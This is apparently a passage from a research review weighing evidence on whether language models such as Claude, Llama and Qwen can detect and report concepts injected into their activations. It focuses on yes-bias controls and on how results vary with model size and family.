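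Singh and colleagues see no evidence that models monitor their own states. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can count as introspection, as long as the report depends on an internal change and isn't just a direct translation of that change into words. Part of this dispute is about how to define introspection. For practical uses, Singh and colleagues have the better case, because a monitor that can't tell a strange prompt from a tampered activation would raise false alarms whenever users wrote something unusual.

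The evidence from small models fits anomaly detection best. Models with two to four billion parameters can detect a large disturbance and locate it, which a bias toward answering "yes" can't fully explain. Nothing suggests that they can reliably identify the injected concept.

The evidence that larger models are better at noticing injected concepts comes mainly from localisation and strength comparison within the Llama and Gemma 4 families. The evidence across families is much weaker, because Qwen 3 4B beat Llama 3.1 8B in Zou and colleagues' test, and Qwen 3 235B detected more than Llama 3.1 405B. Preference training and prompt wording can each matter more than a large difference in size.

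### What the controls mean for Claude

The small-model results also raise the question of whether injection in the original experiment made Claude more likely to say "yes" to any question. Lindsey asked Claude unrelated questions under injection and found no increase in "yes" answers, but the toy example shows that counting answers can miss a shift that affects every question. Requiring Claude to name the right concept doesn't rule this out either, because steering stayed on during the reply and could have made Claude produce the word.

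One reply comes from Lindsey, who tried a version of the prompt that invited Claude to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it could mention the word without claiming a detection. The detection rate was 18%, about the same as before. More importantly, Lederman and Mahowald examined the scores for "yes" and "no" in their two large models. On plain factual questions, injection made "yes" less likely relative to "no" in the middle layers, while on the detection question it made "yes" far more likely. The bias in Llama 3.1 8B therefore doesn't appear in every model.

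Their other controls are less reassuring. At many layers, Qwen 3 235B was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even at one of its best settings, it said 29% of the time that it could feel that it had hands. Lindsey's unrelated questions wouldn't have revealed a bias tied to this kind of prompt.

A yes-bias is therefore a less likely explanation for Claude than for Llama 3.1 8B, but nobody has ruled it out. Ruling it out would require Claude's scores for "yes" and "no" on both the detection question and closely matched controls, which only Anthropic can measure.
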